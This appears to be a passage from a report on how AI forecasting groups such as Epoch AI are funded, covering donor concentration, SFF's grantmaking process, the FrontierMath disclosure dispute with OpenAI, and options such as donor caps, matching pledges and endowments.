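| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Not listed |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | Not listed |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform shared by several donors | None | $20 million | Not listed |
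| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

Taken at face value, the six funders' figures add up to about $800 million for 2026, while Coefficient Giving expects to give more than $1 billion. The $800 million is a rough total because Longview's figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice under different names.

Very little of this money has gone to forecasters. Founders Pledge has paid for some forecasting, though its employee gave no total in the forum debate. The individuals on Epoch's donor list gave between $100,000 and $600,000 each, usually once. Governments mostly appear to be clients. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency bought an analysis of graphics chips in 2025, and the EU's AI Office bought technical advice from Epoch in 2026.

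Some of the alternatives are also too small to replace the funder. SFF's largest outright grant in 2026 was $3.2 million, less than the $5 million Epoch spent in 2025. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could easily afford to fund Epoch, but a group that tests OpenAI's models would have an obvious conflict of interest if the OpenAI Foundation paid most of its salaries.

### Moskovitz's money inside SFF

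SFF looks like the best-established second source. In 2025, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve assessors advised a single donor, Tallinn. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Dustin Moskovitz beside Tallinn as a source of 70 of its 115 grants. For the forecasting groups, the money divides like this:

| Group | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share |
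|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $104,000 | $542,000 | 84% |
| AI Impacts | $112,000 | $239,000 | 68% |
| Sage | $7,000 | $291,000 | 98% |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | None | 0% |

Of the $646,000 that Epoch AI lists under SFF's name, only $104,000 came from a fortune other than Moskovitz's, which is the one behind the funder. That $104,000 is about 0.4% of the gifts Epoch lists for 2026. Epoch's page does not mention Moskovitz, so anyone counting donors from it would treat SFF as a small but separate source of income.

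Across all 115 grants, Moskovitz gave about $29.0 million and Tallinn $25.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also promised about $9.0 million on condition that recipients raise money elsewhere. Moskovitz therefore gave more outright than Tallinn, although people still think of the process as Tallinn's. SFF had estimated that the main round would distribute $14–28 million, and the total reached $63.6 million. Without Moskovitz it would have been about $34.6 million, almost the same as the $34.9 million in 2025. His money therefore seems to have increased what the groups received instead of replacing Tallinn's.

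### Who decides how Moskovitz's money is spent?

SFF's process separates the person who pays from the people who compare applicants. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each assessor estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. The value normally falls as a group gets more, since its most urgent needs come first.
2. Each donor decides how far to rely on each assessor.
3. Software combines those choices and simulates the donors taking turns to fund whatever they value most. When several donors want to fund the same group, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.
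4. The donors look at the result. In the 2023 round, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained, they could also make some final adjustments to the amounts.

If one donor brings $6 million and another $4 million, and both want a group to have $500,000, the first pays $300,000 and the second $200,000. Under this rule, Moskovitz would have paid about 54% of every grant in the 2026 round if the two donors had trusted the same assessors equally. But he paid 84% of Epoch's grant and nothing towards the AI Futures Project's, so the donors' own preferences evidently still made a large difference, whether through the assessors they trusted or through later adjustments.

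The assessors also influenced who received money. Moskovitz's share included $1.2 million for a foundation that works on extending human life, $480,000 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and $25,000 for a history of a research group called Leverage. The funder's AI staff seem very unlikely to have chosen that list. A forecaster those staff turned down could apply to SFF, be judged by different people, and still receive Moskovitz's money.

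In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also set up two separate panels alongside its main one to judge applications by the values of freedom and fairness, according to its *S-Process Tracks*. All three panels can consider the same applicant. SFF changes its assessors regularly, although three of the six people it named in 2024 served again in 2025.

The assessors still come from a small field. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists as assessors Deger Turan, who had become head of Metaculus that year, and Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*. SFF recommended grants to the AI Futures Project in 2024 and Metaculus in 2025. There is no sign that either man favoured his colleagues, and people who know forecasting well enough to judge it have often worked in it. But a group with an unfashionable idea may find that the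 second panel has many of the same friends and opinions as the first.

SFF therefore reduces Epoch's dependence on the judgement of the funder's staff, but only for a small part of its budget. It reduces Epoch's dependence on Moskovitz much less, because he could stop giving by both routes if he lost money or lost interest in AI.

### More donors, one set of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's pooled funds bring in money from other wealthy donors, but its own staff still choose the grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving expanded the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten. More outside money would not have protected applicants to the Forecasting Fund, because it would still have been Coefficient Giving's decision whether to close the fund.

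Lightcone Commons is closer to SFF. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, started it in 2026, using SFF's process and planning a round every three months. Oliver Habryka wrote in its announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), that he expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. The tentative donors included Tallinn, who would give $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz, who would give about $5 million. Together they would supply about three-fifths of a $25 million round.

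The remaining donors were more varied and included two anonymous people and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has traditionally made small grants to individuals and new projects. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* invites anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to take part, and donors can bring their own assessors. For example, a bank economist who wanted better forecasts of AI's effects on wages could bring a friend who understands labour markets as an assessor, which would add both a new source of money and a new opinion.

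People who lost out when the Forecasting Fund closed may also be able to get funding through Lightcone Commons. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* describes a separate application route, sponsored by the research nonprofit Ought, that also enters every applicant in the ordinary round. EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will focus on small, early and speculative projects. Both funds are better suited to a forecaster with a prototype than to an institute with twenty staff.

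### Separate fortunes that could fall together

Tallinn's money is legally and personally separate from Moskovitz's, but both may depend on the same industry. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, whose family funds Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures. Four of the donors a forecasting group might approach had thus invested in the same AI company, though the announcement doesn't show how much each still holds.

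Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI". He asked a few people with relevant knowledge how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether a crash would matter much, since donations to AI safety might be less urgent if AI had stalled.

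That point is fair for AI safety in general but applies less well to forecasting. After a crash, governments and investors would want to know whether AI progress had really slowed or the companies had merely been overpriced. Epoch's data could help answer that, but several of its possible donors would be poorer at the same time.

The next wave of donors will make this link stronger. Berger has estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on their valuations. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say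 they will give away 80% of their equity.

Anthropic's founders would be new donors with their own opinions, which the forecasting groups lack. But they would also own part of a company whose models Epoch tests and whose progress FRI's experts predict. A forecast that AI is about to stall could lower the value of their remaining shares. The current funder has a milder form of this conflict if its main donors still own shares in AI companies, so replacing it with Anthropic's founders would not remove the conflict and could make it worse.

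### Selling to clients: the case of FrontierMath

Clients are the most obviously separate payers, because they want something for themselves. Epoch's best-known contract shows what that can cost.

OpenAI paid Epoch to develop the FrontierMath benchmark, which Epoch published in November 2024 without naming its client. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Some mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark had not known that OpenAI was paying for it.

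After a complaint on LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch held some material back so it could check OpenAI's results itself.

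The secrecy about the client was a real failing, whatever OpenAI did with the problems. A mathematician who knew who the client was might reasonably have refused to help one company measure its product, or asked for more money. Readers of the original announcement also had no reason to ask who could see the answers. Many critics focused on whether OpenAI had cheated, but there was no good evidence that it had.

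Epoch remained willing to publish results unfavorable to OpenAI, a company that had paid it and might do so again. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The two results weren't strictly comparable, since Epoch used an updated set of problems and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power.

In 2026 OpenAI paid Epoch again, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program to verify solutions to a newer set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind, OpenAI's competitor, paid Epoch to evaluate a mathematical AI system on FrontierMath. Having rival clients gives Epoch some protection, because each would object if the test favoured the other. But Epoch was evaluating DeepMind's system on a test that OpenAI had commissioned and partly seen.

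Epoch AI now publishes rules for choosing clients. Besides preferring important decision-makers and useful projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. That promise covers arrangements like OpenAI's part in FrontierMath, which Epoch disclosed late, but it doesn't address the timing of disclosure. A stricter rule would require Epoch to name the client before contributors start work, and to say who can see the answers when it publishes the test.

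The rules let Epoch keep sensitive work for governments private and leave engagements under $30,000 off its list. These exceptions seem reasonable, though a small contract with an AI company could matter more to readers than a large one with an electricity research institute.

Client income would also be concentrated. Epoch lists 17 engagements, eight of them with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it measures, and three with public bodies. If Epoch replaced its grants by selling more of what it sells now, it would depend partly on the companies its data describe instead of on a donor that uses the data.

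Contracts and small gifts together seem to have brought in about $345,000 in 2025, and Epoch would have needed roughly ten times that to cover the year's spending without the funder. If it had sold enough work to make up the difference, some of its staff would have been doing research for one hedge fund instead of building a database that anyone can use. A moderate amount of client work makes sense as a check on whether the data are useful, especially if public bodies and companies outside AI pay for most of it.

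### Should one donor's share be capped?

A cap would stop a group from taking more than a fixed fraction of its income from one donor. Its effect depends on how much the group can raise elsewhere:

Largest possible income = income from others ÷ (1 − cap)

Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025, including about $1.7 million from other funders. The table shows how various caps would have worked that year.

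| Cap on the funder's share | Most the funder could give | Epoch's total income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.7 million | $3.5 million |
| Two-thirds | $3.5 million | $5.2 million |
| 80% | $6.9 million | $8.6 million |

The 50% cap would have forced Epoch to cut its $5 million of spending by nearly a third. Under a two-thirds cap, it could have covered its spending but saved almost nothing, so it would have had more diverse income but a much shorter runway. An immediate cap could therefore make a group less secure, at least for the first few years.

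A cap is also easy to get round by accident. If SFF counts as a separate donor, Moskovitz's $542,000 to Epoch through SFF would allow the funder to give another $542,000 under a 50% cap, so Epoch could take more money from the same fortune. A useful cap would have to count Moskovitz and the funder as one donor when measuring dependence on a single fortune, and count the funder's pooled donors as one when measuring dependence on the funder's judgement.

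Matching pledges are gentler, because a group that fails to find new supporters loses only the matching money. Under the scheme in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, a donor promises to add, say, two dollars for every dollar a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. This gives the group a strong reason to look for new supporters, and one of the scheme's stated aims is to make recipients more independent. SFF offered no such pledge to Epoch, AI Impacts, Sage or the AI Futures Project in 2026. Coefficient Giving could add one to its next grant to FRI, which has more than a year left to find other donors.

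### Regranting and endowments

The funder could also give its forecasting budget to outside assessors and let them choose the recipients. This would separate the choice of recipients from the source of the money more thoroughly than a cap would, and it needn't cost much. Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% of the grants it distributes, of which 2% goes to the assessors. That fee would be about $1.1 million on Epoch's October 2026 grant, more than the funder presumably spends on reviewing one familiar grantee, but only $10,000 on a $200,000 grant to a new forecaster.

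The bigger drawback is that Lightcone Commons lets donors leave whenever they like and doesn't ask them to promise anything in advance. This is a good way to attract cautious donors, but Epoch can't hire someone to maintain a database for three years when the next round may have half as much money. The funder would do better to promise a panel a fixed sum for several years and give up the right to adjust the panel's choices. This would stop the funder from steering the money towards its own questions, which is the purpose of the arrangement but also the most likely reason for a donor to refuse it.

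In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published recommendations beyond what Tallinn had agreed to fund, so that other donors could use its assessors' work. If Coefficient Giving published the good forecasting proposals it didn't fund, with the applicants' permission, a smaller donor could fund one without repeating the whole investigation.

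The $125 million endowment that Epoch would need is about an eighth of what the funder expects to spend on AI in 2026. A donor who thinks AI may transform the world within ten years also has little reason to pay for forecasts in 2060. A fund designed to run out would be more realistic. If its investments earned 4% a year, a fund that paid out $5 million at the end of each year for ten years would need

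$5 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 = $40.6 million

That sum is less than a third of what a permanent endowment would cost, and Epoch's October grant alone equals more than half of it. For ten years, no grantmaker could cut off the group's funding for publishing something unwelcome. But no grantmaker could step in if the work became poor either, so the group would need a board willing to do so, with more members from outside the small circle that Epoch's directors now come from.
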